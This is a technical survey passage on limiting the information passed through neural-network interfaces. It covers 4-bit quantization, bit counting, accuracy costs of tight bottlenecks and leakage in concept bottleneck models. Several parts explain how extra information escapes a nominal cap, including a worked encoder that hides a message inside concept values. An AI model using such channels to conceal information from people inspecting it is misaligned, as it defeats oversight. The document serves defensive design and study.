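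Wider models can carry more bits per activation. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model with 8,192 dimensions. At 4 bits per value, each activation can carry up to 32,768 bits, and even at one bit per value it can carry 8,192. Lower precision alone therefore cannot bring an ordinary activation down to tens of bits, so the designer also has to pass fewer values.

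Four bits give only 16 patterns, so practical formats add shared scales. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), also by NVIDIA, describes a format whose values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative. Each block of 16 neighbouring values shares an 8-bit scale, chosen so that the block's largest value fits the format's range. A 32-bit scale also applies to the whole tensor, the array that contains the blocks. Including its share of the block scale, each value uses (16 × 4 + 8)/16 = 4.5 bits. A similar format, MXFP4, shares one 8-bit scale among 32 values and uses 4.25 bits per value.

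### How well language models tolerate 4-bit values

Many results on low precision concern models that already exist. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares versions of a 375-billion-parameter model that all store their weights in 4 bits. Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well lowered the average score on three benchmarks by 0.74 points, while rounding them to 8 bits lowered it by only 0.07. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that moving one model from 16 bits to NVFP4 left its score on a software-repair benchmark unchanged at 52.2%, lowered its score on a test of command-line work from 24.4% to 22.1%, and raised its score on a test of professional tasks from 17.2% to 19.1%.

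The method of rounding can matter more than the number of bits. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) quantizes the attention cache, which stores information about earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59.80% on nine tasks with a 16-bit cache, 54.09% with a simple 4-bit version and 59.82% with an improved 4-bit version. Training with rounded activations can also help. In *QATFactory* (2026), it raised one model's average accuracy from 57.8% to 66.0% in the 4-bit format MXFP4, but in NVFP4, another 4-bit format, training with 16-bit activations worked at least as well.

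Developers can also do much of a model's training in 4-bit arithmetic. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge and reasoning test, compared with 62.62% for an 8-bit baseline. It did worse on coding, scoring 56.67% against the baseline's 59.52%. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* extends the method to 20 trillion tokens and reports an average gap in training loss below 0.4%. To measure this gap, NVIDIA switched copies of the partly trained model to 16 bits and trained them for another 74 billion tokens. Because the copies started from weights produced by 4-bit training, a model trained in 16 bits throughout might have shown a larger gap.

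In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit training methods with 16-bit runs of up to a trillion tokens. Their best method ended with a loss gap of less than 1.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model and less than 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter one. Both runs kept the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. When they quantized every layer of the smaller model, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

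Quantization can slow the learning of facts more than the rise in loss suggests. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small language models on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. With simulated NVFP4 arithmetic, the models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to learn the same facts, although their loss was only 0.5% higher. When the biographies were mixed into web text, the models needed 1.52 times as many exposures and their loss was 2% higher. Rounding only the backward pass barely changed the loss but still slowed the learning of facts, so part of the slowdown comes from rounding the gradients, which an interface cap does not require.

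Losing a single bit of precision can also remove an ability. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, proved that for every p, there is a task based on string equality that a one-layer transformer can compute with p-bit fixed-point arithmetic but not with p − 1 bits. The theorem covers the arithmetic of a single layer, so it does not establish how many bits an interface in a deep network needs.

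These results show that models can work with coarse values when they have thousands of them, but not that a model could work with an interface of only 20 or 100 bits.

A "4-bit model" also usually has no point where everything passes at 4 bits. In NVIDIA's training method, the large matrix multiplications take 4-bit inputs but produce 16- or 32-bit outputs, and attention and embeddings stay at higher precision. The released model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses 4-bit values only in its experts, the subnetworks it chooses between for each token. Its other layers and attention cache stay in 16 bits. A model trained in 4 bits may not use 4-bit values afterwards. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) notes that researchers still evaluate such models in 16 bits, as NVIDIA did with its 12-billion-parameter model.

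### What to count and what to close

An interface often carries more than its nominal number of bits. Suppose a designer quantizes a 4,096-dimensional activation to NVFP4 but keeps its 41 largest values, about 1%, at 16 bits because rounding these outliers would cause large errors.

| Part of the interface | Maximum bits |
|---|---|
| 4,096 values at 4 bits | 16,384 |
| 256 block scales at 8 bits | 2,048 |
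| One tensor scale at 32 bits | 32 |
| 12 extra bits for each of 41 outliers | 492 |
| Which 41 values are outliers | 327 |
| Total | 19,283 |

The last row applies only if the outliers' positions vary with the input, because the decoder can then learn something from the positions alone. Some methods add whole values instead. *ARCQuant* (2026) uses extra channels to bring 4-bit activations close to 8-bit accuracy, and each one adds to the count.

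Scales matter far more in an interface that carries few bits. Ten values with four levels each carry at most 20 bits, but one 32-bit scale computed from the input raises the cap to 52 bits. The designer can avoid this by fixing the scale after training. A scale shared by a whole tensor can also carry information between tokens or users processed together, since one large value changes the scale for all of them.

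Soft relaxations must be turned off when the model is in use. Agustsson and Theis point out that a smooth approximation to rounding creates no bottleneck without noise, because the decoder can invert it. Even the straight-through formula, z + (e − z), can leak information when used with a codebook. It equals e in exact arithmetic, but computers round each step. With e = 0.1 in 32-bit arithmetic, the decoder receives 0.10000002 if z = 1 and 0.09997559 if z = 1,000, so it gets information about z beyond which codebook entry was chosen.

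The encoder converts its state to a whole number from 0 to N − 1, and the decoder looks up the corresponding values in a fixed table. This conversion removes any leftover digits, soft values or variable scales that could carry extra information. If the encoder can also choose how many codes to send, the designer has to count every possible sequence. For example, sending zero, one or two four-level codes gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 states, or about 4.4 bits, compared with 4 bits for always sending two codes.

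The decoder must also have no other source of information about the input, because a cap on the codes doesn't limit what the decoder learns from elsewhere. In the depth and object-labelling models of Mentzer and colleagues, the decoder can see the original photograph as well as the codes. Removing the photograph from the encoder and decoder lowered panoptic quality from 43.2 to 40.2 with FSQ and from 43.4 to 39.0 with VQ.

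### Auditing quantization and noise

Auditing a noisy interface means checking both the signal bound and the noise, partly with statistical tests over many runs. With an integer interface, the designer counts the possible integers and checks that nothing else reaches the decoder. An integer interface also needs no random numbers, and a deterministic encoder always sends the same integer for the same input, so repeating an input reveals nothing new.

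Noise is easier to train with than rounding because gradients pass through it exactly, whereas the straight-through gradients used for rounding are biased. A designer can train with uniform noise and round afterwards, much as Foerster and colleagues did with Gaussian noise.

A quantized interface also carries short messages more reliably than a noisy one. A two-level value can carry a yes-or-no message without error in a single use, but a real number with Gaussian noise and the same 1-bit capacity cannot. An encoder with a 20-bit integer interface can send any 20-bit message without error in a single use, so a designer who wants to block a message of a given length has to set the cap well below that length.

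## What tight limits cost in task performance

A cap low enough to block an unwanted message still has to leave room for the task. Naming one of ten equally likely classes takes 3.3 bits, and naming one of 1,000 takes about 10. A model that makes some mistakes needs less. For M equally likely classes and an error rate of e, Fano's inequality gives the minimum:

I(X;Z) ≥ log₂ M − H(e) − e log₂(M − 1)

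With 1,000 classes, 80% accuracy requires at least 7.3 bits and 50% accuracy at least 4. An encoder that already knows the label can reach these minimums exactly by sending a random wrong label 20% or 50% of the time. A real encoder has to work out the label from the input, and the accuracy lost to a tight limit depends heavily on how much of that work it can finish before the interface.

### Handwritten digits

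Alemi and colleagues compared a VIB with an ordinary network on MNIST. The ordinary network misclassified 1.38% of the test images and the VIB misclassified 1.13%, a difference of 25 images out of 10,000. Other common remedies for overfitting had error rates between 1.34% and 1.40% in the same experiment. One of them, a penalty on overconfident predictions, had reached 1.17% in its inventors' own tests, so the VIB's advantage in accuracy is small.

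The best results came at average rates of roughly 10 to 100 bits per image, so a limit in this range did not reduce accuracy. Errors rose sharply below 3.3 bits, and some gap between this threshold and the best range is unsurprising because a noisy interface needs spare capacity. At higher rates, the interface carried more information about the training labels, but not necessarily about the test labels.

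### A late interface on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Alemi and colleagues took the 1,536 values that an already trained classifier, Inception-ResNet-v2, computes just before its last layer. They passed these through two new layers of 1,024 units each, then an interface of 1,024 random values, and finally a linear layer that predicted the class.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average rate per image |
|---|---|---|
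| Original network | 80.4% | No limit |
| New layers, ordinary interface | 78.75% | No limit |
| New layers, VIB with β = 0 | 78.87% | Over 10,000 bits |
| New layers, VIB with β = 0.01 | 80.12% | About 45 bits |

With the penalty, the new layers gained 1.25 percentage points but stayed 0.28 points below the original network. Alemi and colleagues attribute the gap to too little training or poorly chosen settings.

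The original network did almost all of the image recognition before the interface. It had already learned from the ImageNet labels, and one linear layer can classify its 1,536 values with 80.4% accuracy. A designer could skip the VIB, let the original network choose a class, and send only the number of that class. This interface has 1,000 states, so it can carry at most 10 bits, and it keeps the full 80.4% accuracy. The 45-bit result therefore provides little evidence about interfaces whose decoders still have substantial processing to do.

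The 45 bits are also an average. Because a divergence is never negative, at most a tenth of the images used to measure the rate can have a divergence above 450 bits, ten times the average. A hard cap of 450 bits would alter the encoder's output only for those images, which are probably far fewer than a tenth. A cap of 45 bits could alter it for a large share of the images, and Alemi and colleagues did not measure how that would affect accuracy.

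Narrowing the interface made the classifier harder to fool. Alemi and colleagues altered 30 images to make each network classify them as soccer balls. This worked on all 30 images with the original network but on only 17 with the VIB network, and the changes to the images had to be about three times as large. The protection was partial, because the VIB network also misclassified the other 13 images as something other than soccer balls.

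### Why an early interface needs more bits

Suppose the input is a 20-digit binary number and the task is to decide whether it is prime. If the encoder can test for primality, it sends the answer in 1 bit. If it can only choose which digits to forward, it has to send all 20, because changing any digit can change the answer. The minimum for an ideal encoder is 1 bit in both cases.

An interface after the first few layers of an image classifier resembles the second case. Those layers can detect edges and patches of colour but can't yet identify which of them belong to a dog. They have to pass on much of what might matter, and the decoder has to separate the relevant parts from the rest. Deeper layers can discard most of this evidence because they have already used it to infer more about what the image shows.

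If this argument is right, a 45-bit limit near the input of an ImageNet classifier would probably lower accuracy by far more than 0.28 points. Alemi and colleagues tested only a bottleneck late in the network, and left bottlenecks at several or all layers to future work.

### Several encoders that each see part of the input

A related experiment kept the interface in the same place and varied how much the encoder could work out. Saidutta and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, over noisy radio links. In one version, a single sender saw the whole photograph. In another, four senders each saw one quarter and could not communicate, so none could determine the label alone. Total capacity was the same in both.

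| Senders and training method | What the capacity limits | 12 bits | 16 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sender, VIB loss | Average over images | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| Four senders, VIB loss | Average over images | 79.9% | 81.8% | 83.2% |
| Four senders, penalty on power | Average over images | 79.6% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Four senders, fixed power | Every image | 69.6% | 71.4% | 73.7% |

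With a single sender, accuracy was almost as high at 12 bits as at 20, so the link's capacity was probably no longer limiting it. With four senders and the same VIB loss, accuracy was 10.4 points lower than with one sender at 12 bits and 7.4 points lower at 20. Part of this gap may come from processing the quarters separately, which would reduce accuracy even over a perfect link. But the gap narrows as capacity grows, as one would expect if the senders have to transmit evidence instead of conclusions.

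Dividing the link among more senders did not reduce accuracy. With 16 senders sharing 20 bits, or only 1.25 bits each on average, accuracy was 83.4%. However, their views overlapped, unlike the four quarters.

Only the last row of the table has a hard cap, imposed by scaling every transmission to the same power. Accuracy was about ten points lower than with a penalty on average power. Even at 20 bits, the capped version did worse than either of the other four-sender versions at 12 bits. This is probably because, under an average limit, a sender whose quarter of the image shows only sky can transmit weakly and save power for more informative images. With fixed power, it must always transmit at full strength and can't use signal strength to convey confidence. A limit on maximum power would at least let it transmit weakly, but Saidutta and colleagues did not try one. Accuracy measured under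 an average limit therefore may not hold under a hard cap of the same size.

The task matters as much as the encoder. When a network used the 12 to 20 bits to reconstruct the photograph and a separate classifier labelled the reconstruction, accuracy was only 33% to 39%. With ordinary JPEG2000 compression it was 10%, no better than guessing. Twenty bits are enough to specify the kind of object in a photograph, but they are less than a thousandth of the photograph's data.

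### When training fails before the bits run out

Experiments with the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) show that a tight penalty can make training collapse even when the interface could carry the answer. CEB's setting ρ is the natural logarithm of γ, the weight on label information. Lowering ρ tightens the interface, and at ρ = 0 a sufficiently powerful network should send only the label.

Fischer trained 60 networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. At ρ = 0, the measured information in the CEB networks settled at 3.3 bits, and their accuracy stayed high. Ordinary VIB networks also reached 3.3 bits but were noticeably less accurate. Tightening the limit further, to ρ = −1, caused a large drop in accuracy and only slightly improved resistance to manipulated images.

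The figure of 3.3 bits is a lower bound, so the interfaces may have carried more. Fischer estimated it by comparing how likely each interface value was for its own input with how likely it was, on average, for all the inputs in a batch. This method can underestimate mutual information but can't overestimate it on average. The experiment is good evidence that a tight penalty can preserve accuracy, but not that a cap of 3.3 bits would.

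On larger tasks, the tightest settings often kept networks from learning at all. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained dozens of ImageNet classifiers. A moderate setting improved them. It lowered the error rate of ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network, from 24.0% to 22.8% without image augmentation. But at the tightest setting, ρ = 0, ResNet50 did not learn, even with layers twice as wide. ResNet152, which has about three times as many layers, learned only after the researchers changed other training settings, and it then reached about 72% accuracy, compared with 80.1% at ρ = 3.

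Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. In Fischer and Alemi's experiments, networks of one design learned only at ρ = 1 or above and did no better than chance at lower values. Fischer used a deeper network and reached 97.51% at ρ = 0, compared with 97.06% at ρ = 5. Each figure is the best of three networks, chosen by test accuracy, so luck may explain some of the 0.45-point difference.

These failures more likely come from the usual cause of collapse, a penalty that outweighs the task loss early in training, than from insufficient information, since a network can send the label at ρ = 0. Fischer also replaced the labels of Fashion MNIST with random ones. Ordinary networks eventually memorised them, but no VIB or CEB network with ρ below 6 learned anything in 100 passes through the data, even though a random label takes only 3.3 bits to send.

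Fischer and Alemi annealed ρ, starting at 100 and lowering it over the first 12,000 training steps. This helped, but ResNet50 still failed at ρ = 0. Saidutta and colleagues found that performance fell by only around 1% when a trained network was used at a capacity 8 bits different from the one it was trained with.

In their CEB experiments on ImageNet, Fischer and Alemi added noise to the interface during training and removed it for testing, and they did not report how many bits the interface carried. Their accuracies therefore measure the effect of training with a penalty, not the performance of a limited interface in use. A designer who leaves the noise on would have to measure accuracy again.

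Searching for the strongest workable penalty also takes computing time. In *Hyper-VIB*, Peng, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a separate CIFAR-10 classifier for each value of β, which took 66 hours in total. Training a single network that adjusts its weights to any chosen β took 9 hours. In the separate networks, accuracy fell quickly once β was too large. The interface had 64 noisy values with a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, which allows about 213 bits under an average-power limit, so these results are weak evidence about tighter limits.

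### Agents that need a few bits at a time

An agent that already sees its surroundings may need very little information from an interface. *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* tests agents that walk through mazes of connected rooms. The decoder receives a view of the nearby squares directly, and only the position of the goal passes through the interface. A small network uses the view to determine whether the agent reads the goal position at that step. The experiment compares these agents with agents that have an ordinary VIB, which read the goal through a noisy interface at every step, and with agents that have no bottleneck.

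The agents trained in small mazes, and the researchers then measured how often they reached the goal in larger ones.

| Agent | 6 rooms | 12 rooms | Finding an object, medium rooms | Finding an object, large rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 66% | 49% | 40% | 24% |
| VIB | 72% | 55% | 46% | 22% |
| Variational bandwidth bottleneck | 82% | 60% | 64% | 52% |

A tight interface helped here. The agent needs the goal's location mainly at doorways, and an agent that relies on the exact position at every step may learn behavior that works only in the small mazes. The bandwidth bottleneck agent accessed the goal's location mostly near junctions.

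In the navigation task, the VIB agents used 4.45 bits per step on average. The paper gives 3.92 bits for the agents with the bandwidth bottleneck, which read the goal at only 20% of steps. This figure is not a valid bound, because the encoder's output passes without noise whenever they read the goal. The true amount of information may still be small, because a maze has a limited number of squares. The VIB figure is more reliable, although it too is an average.

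An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so 4.45 bits per step allows more than 2,200 bits over a full-length episode, far more than it takes to specify the position of a goal.

The same method also reduced how often agents read messages from one another, without capping the length of the messages. When six agents had to reach separate landmarks, they ended slightly closer to their targets if they read messages 23% of the time than if they read them at every step, with average distances of 4.72 and 4.85. With ten agents, the average distances were 5.22 for reading 34% of the time and 5.44 for reading at every step.

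In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) limit the information used over a whole episode instead of at each step. Their agent learns to predict its next interface value from the current value and its own action, and training penalizes only the information that this prediction missed. When a car drives down an empty road, for example, the next view is easy to predict and needs few bits. Eysenbach and colleagues report up to five times the reward of a standard information bottleneck at the same number of bits, so a poor training method can make a limit seem to reduce performance much more than it has to.

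Part of this saving comes from the agent changing its behaviour. Overtaking in traffic requires close attention to other cars, so an agent with few bits available leaves a larger gap and stays behind, and it may arrive later. A tight limit can therefore make an agent more cautious instead of causing errors, and a designer has to decide whether that is acceptable. The limit also applies to the average over episodes, so a single episode can exceed it.

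### Reward models and information that training did not need

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Indicating which of two answers is better takes only 1 bit, but a reward model usually scores each answer separately. Each score has to rank its answer correctly among many others, which takes more than 1 bit.

Reward models often rely on superficial features that happen to accompany good answers in the training data. An information bottleneck might remove these features. In *Compression at a Cost* (ICML 2026), Liu and Shukla tested this idea on reward models trained to judge safety. They compared the features present before and after the bottleneck using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal values into more interpretable features.

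Liu and Shukla's bottleneck removed all the superficial features they tracked, but also weakened features relevant to safety. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, ordinary models had a higher average score than the best bottlenecked one. They describe the bottlenecked models as specialised safety auditors that had lost much of their general ability to judge answers. Their abstract gives the strength of the penalty but not how many bits the bottleneck let through, so the result can't establish how narrow an interface a reward model could tolerate.

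A penalty removes information that does little to reduce the training loss. For the maze agents, this was detail that would have misled them in larger mazes. For the reward models, some of it was probably information that was rarely needed for safety judgements but was needed for others. A designer who tests a narrow interface only on examples like the training data will not notice when the penalty has removed information needed elsewhere.

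### Where tens of bits are enough

A limit of tens of bits is easiest to justify when the encoder can finish most of the task and the answer is short. An image classifier with an interface late in the network loses little or no accuracy at an average of 10 to 100 bits, and sending the chosen class as an integer sets a hard cap at the minimum number of bits. A few bits per step also seem to be enough to guide an agent that can see its surroundings. When several encoders each see part of an image, 12 to 20 bits are workable but reduce performance considerably, and a hard cap reduces it further.

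Tasks that require detail can need far more, such as the 9,216 bits that the VQ-VAE used for a photograph.

Neither these experiments nor the work on 4-bit language models put a limit of tens of bits between the layers of a language model, or on the internal values in which such a model might reason. Producing language can require many bits. To make a decoder write a particular 20-word sentence, with each word a free choice among 1,000 equally likely ones, the interface must carry about 200 bits. It could send 10 bits before each word, but a limit of 10 bits per use would then allow 200 bits over the sentence and 10,000 bits over a 1,000-word page.

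## Whether tight limits stop leakage in concept bottleneck models

A limit in bits restricts how much information passes through an interface. The designer of a concept bottleneck model also wants to restrict which information passes, because each value should describe only its named concept.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Koh and colleagues, describes three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the decoder learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the decoder then learns from the encoder's scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, so a low λ puts little weight on predicting the concepts correctly.

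### Extra information in soft scores

Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that the additional information in soft scores can make the decoder harder to interpret. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) traced concept predictions back to parts of the input and found that the predictions did not correspond to anything meaningful there. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), this happened with all three kinds of training, but joint and sequential training also tended to put extra input information into the scores.

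A limit in bits can address only the extra information a score carries. A score for wing colour that responds to the photograph's background may carry no more than the one bit it should, but that bit describes the background instead of the wing.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) show the extra information in a small experiment in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Their model has two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is yes if either is present. When they trained it jointly with λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the answer. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of these scores resembled the answer's more than the concept's.

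### Binary concepts

Rounding each score to yes or no caps the interface at one bit per concept, but this can still be far more than the task needs. Researchers often test these models on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 binary concepts. The interface can then carry 112 bits, although identifying one of 200 species takes at most 7.6 bits. Fourteen bits are enough to give every photograph its own number, so an encoder could identify the exact photograph using an eighth of the interface's capacity.

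The correct concept labels use little of this capacity. Galliamov and colleagues follow the usual practice of giving every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote. The species then determines all 112 labels, so together they carry at most 7.6 bits.

The encoder can send other information only by getting some concepts wrong. The hard models that Galliamov and colleagues list for CUB predicted 95.6% of concepts correctly, or about five errors per photograph. At this error rate, the pattern of errors could carry up to 29 bits, nearly four times the number needed to identify the species.

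Whether the decoder can use that pattern depends on training. In independent training, the decoder learns only from true concepts, and nothing rewards the encoder for making its errors informative. Parisini and colleagues reserve the term "hard" for binary models trained this way and argue that such models cannot leak by definition. But under the broader definition, errors that reveal anything else about the photograph still count as leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage through hard concepts too, though less than through soft ones.

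On CUB, joint training seems to gain little from leakage through binary concepts. Galliamov and colleagues report that moving from independent to joint training raises accuracy from 64.4% to 65.0% with hard concepts and from 63.9% to 70.8% with soft concepts. In both cases, joint training lets the decoder adapt to the encoder's errors, so most of the soft model's larger gain probably comes from its graded scores.

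### Limiting the total or only the excess

Let C be the true concept and Z the interface value meant to describe it. Because Z depends on C only through the input X, the total information splits into two parts:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;C) + I(Z;X|C)

I(Z;C) is the information the value Z carries about its concept C. Leakage is I(Z;X|C), the information Z carries about the input X once the concept is known. If the total is limited to B bits, leakage can be as high as B − I(Z;C) bits.

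Suppose the model adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to a value whose power is at most 9. The value can then carry up to ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits, by the capacity formula. If the concept is present in half of the inputs, an encoder that sends +3 for yes and −3 for no conveys about 0.99 bits, which leaves room for another 0.67 bits.

An encoder can use this spare capacity to send a hidden yes-or-no message without noticeably harming the concept. It sends a value of size 1.9 or 3.7, depending on the message, and makes it positive if the concept is present and negative if it is absent. The average power is 8.65, which is within the limit. Decoding the sign recovers the concept 98.6% of the time, and decoding the size recovers the message 82% of the time. With 112 such values, the interface can carry up to 186 bits, at least 74 more than 112 binary concepts need.

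Clipping every value to between −3 and 3 lowers McKellips' cap to 1.29 bits, which is still more than the concept needs. A total limit of 1 bit would suit a concept present in half of the inputs. But a concept present in only a tenth of them has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the same limit would leave 0.53 bits for other information.

A penalty on I(Z;X|C) applies only to the information Z carries about X beyond the concept C. Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck uses the same penalty, with the label in place of the concept.

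### Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models

Almudévar and colleagues built this penalty into what they call Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models. For each input, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ for every concept j, and the model adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to produce the interface value zⱼ. Each value also has a target tⱼ that depends only on the true concept. For a binary concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The loss for one example is

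loss = task loss + β Σ concept lossⱼ + γ Σ D(p(zⱼ|x)‖q(zⱼ|cⱼ))

Here q(zⱼ|cⱼ) is a Gaussian of variance 1 centred on the target. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has only the task loss and the concept loss. Because both Gaussians have the same variance, the divergence reduces to

D = ½(μⱼ − tⱼ)² nats

Averaged over inputs, this is an upper bound on I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), for the same reason that the rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z). An encoder that always sends the correct target incurs no penalty. The encoder with the hidden message moves its values 1.1 below the target or 0.7 above it, so its average penalty is γ times 0.43 nats.

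Like other penalties, this one doesn't cap the information each value can carry. A designer could add a cap by clipping each mean to within 0.5 of the nearer target and continuing to add noise when the model is in use. The divergence from the nearer target would then be at most 0.18 bits for any input, so each value could carry at most 1.18 bits.

#### How they measured leakage

Almudévar and colleagues left some known features of the images out of the concept set and called them nuisances. They trained one classifier to predict each nuisance from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the interface values together. Each classifier gives an estimate of the nuisance's remaining entropy. The score is the difference between the two estimates divided by the nuisance's total entropy, which is the share of uncertainty that the interface removes beyond what the true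 concepts remove. If a nuisance has 3 bits of entropy, a score of 28.1% means that the interface adds about 0.84 bits of information about it.

On MPI3D, a set of images of objects held by a robot arm, the task was to name the object's shape. The arm's horizontal position, a nuisance variable related to the task, was withheld. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. The table gives the leakage and accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model and of the new model with the weakest and strongest penalties tested.

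| Dataset | Leakage: no penalty | Weak | Strong | Accuracy: no penalty | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

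On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed all the measured leakage but also cut accuracy by three quarters. Two other designs, whose decoders read only binary concepts, reached 24.2% accuracy, so these concepts alone seem to allow an accuracy of about a quarter. Those two designs still had leakage scores of 24% and 28%, because Almudévar and colleagues measured the values before rounding. Finding out what reaches the decoder requires measuring after rounding.

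The penalty removed nuisances unrelated to the task much more easily. The ordinary model's values reduced uncertainty about the arm's vertical position on MPI3D by 7.4% and about orientation on Shapes3D by 20.6%. Even the weakest penalty brought both figures to zero, since keeping this information did not reduce the task loss.

#### Why leakage remained on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty reduced leakage by less than one percentage point. This may be partly because the strong setting was γ = 0.5 there, but γ = 5 on MPI3D. Almudévar and colleagues say that leakage is difficult to remove completely on highly varied images, and suggest that doing so depends on how capable the encoder is.

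The form of the penalty is another possible explanation. The CIFAR-10 models predicted only about 85% of the concepts correctly, while every model reached 100% on MPI3D and Shapes3D. If an encoder can tell only that a concept is present with probability p, the mean that minimises the expected penalty is the weighted average of the two targets, 3(2p − 1). For p = 0.8 this is 1.8. The penalty therefore favours a score between the two targets when the encoder is unsure, and that score reveals something about the image beyond whether the concept is present.

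#### Effects on concepts and corrections

Removing leakage with the strong penalty lowered concept accuracy by only half a percentage point on CUB and AwA2 and did not change it on CIFAR-10.

The penalty also made corrections more reliable. In ordinary models, replacing many predicted concepts with the true ones sometimes increased the error, because it also erased the extra information the decoder relied on. Models with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections. On AwA2, where all models leaked little, the method made almost no difference.

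### Why accuracy has to fall when concepts are incomplete

Let Y be the correct answer, and let C and Z now stand for all the concepts and all the interface values. Then

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;C) + I(X;Z|C)

The interface Z and the true concepts C together are at least as informative about the answer as Z alone. Once C is known, Z cannot add more information about the answer than it adds about the input. So if there is no leakage, Z carries no more information about the answer than C does.

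Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Its concepts are features of the biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. Suppose the concepts narrow the choice to two equally likely treatments. A model without leakage can be right at most half the time. One bit of leakage about whether the cancer has spread could make it right every time, but a doctor reading the concepts would not know why it chose that treatment.

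Leakage also tends to increase when the set of concepts is incomplete. When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of the concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. It also rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the answer was a nonlinear function of the concepts but the decoder was a single linear layer. Even if the concepts are complete, such a decoder cannot combine them correctly, so the encoder computes part of the combination and passes on the result.

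A designer can add the missing concepts if somebody can name and label them. Almudévar and colleagues suggest a separate interface value for whatever the concepts do not cover. If this extra value is capped, for example to an integer from 0 to 15, the designer can recover some accuracy while limiting the unexplained information in it to 4 bits. The concept values would still need the penalty or their own cap.

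### Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models

Galliamov and colleagues report that limiting information can improve accuracy. Their method penalises the total information I(X;Z) in the concept scores, including information about the concepts themselves.

They tested two versions. One estimates I(X;Z) from random batches of training examples and adds it, weighted by β, to the task and concept losses. The other rewards higher entropy in the scores, computed from their noise levels, instead of estimating the information directly. In both versions, the encoder sets a mean and a noise level for each concept, so nothing caps the information.

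The table shows their results for soft concepts with joint training. aPY is a set of images in 32 everyday classes.

| Dataset | No penalty | Entropy version | Information version | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 91.9% |
| AwA2 | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| aPY | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% |

On CUB, both versions improved every concept bottleneck design in the main comparison by 0.4 to 4.7 points. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and the design with hard concepts and independent training fell from 83.6% to 82.3% with the entropy version. On aPY, the simpler designs gained about five or six points, while the designs that were already strongest changed by one point or less.

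The smallest gains are uncertain. For hard concepts with joint training on CUB, the main results list 65.5% for the information version and 65.0% without a penalty, but an appendix lists 64.7% for the same information version. Training length mattered more than the penalty. Ten times as many passes through the data raised the unpenalised soft model from 70.8% to 79.5%, though the information version still led by 1.5 points after the longer training.

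It is also unclear whether less information caused the gains. Accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% as β changed from 0.1 to 0.9. In the soft model with joint training, the penalised versions had more total information about the input than the unpenalised one. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the unpenalised model discards useful features, while the penalised versions keep them and remove only noise. Alternatively, the random noise in the scores may reduce overfitting regardless of the penalty.

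### Why the papers differ on accuracy

The two papers used different sets of concepts. Galliamov and colleagues used all 112 concepts on CUB. Parisini and colleagues found that a decoder given the true values of this complete set identifies every species. With complete concepts, a model can in principle have perfect accuracy without leakage. Almudévar and colleagues withheld some features to test for them. Their CUB models had concepts from only 12 of 27 attribute groups, and on MPI3D the remaining concepts carried little information about the answer.

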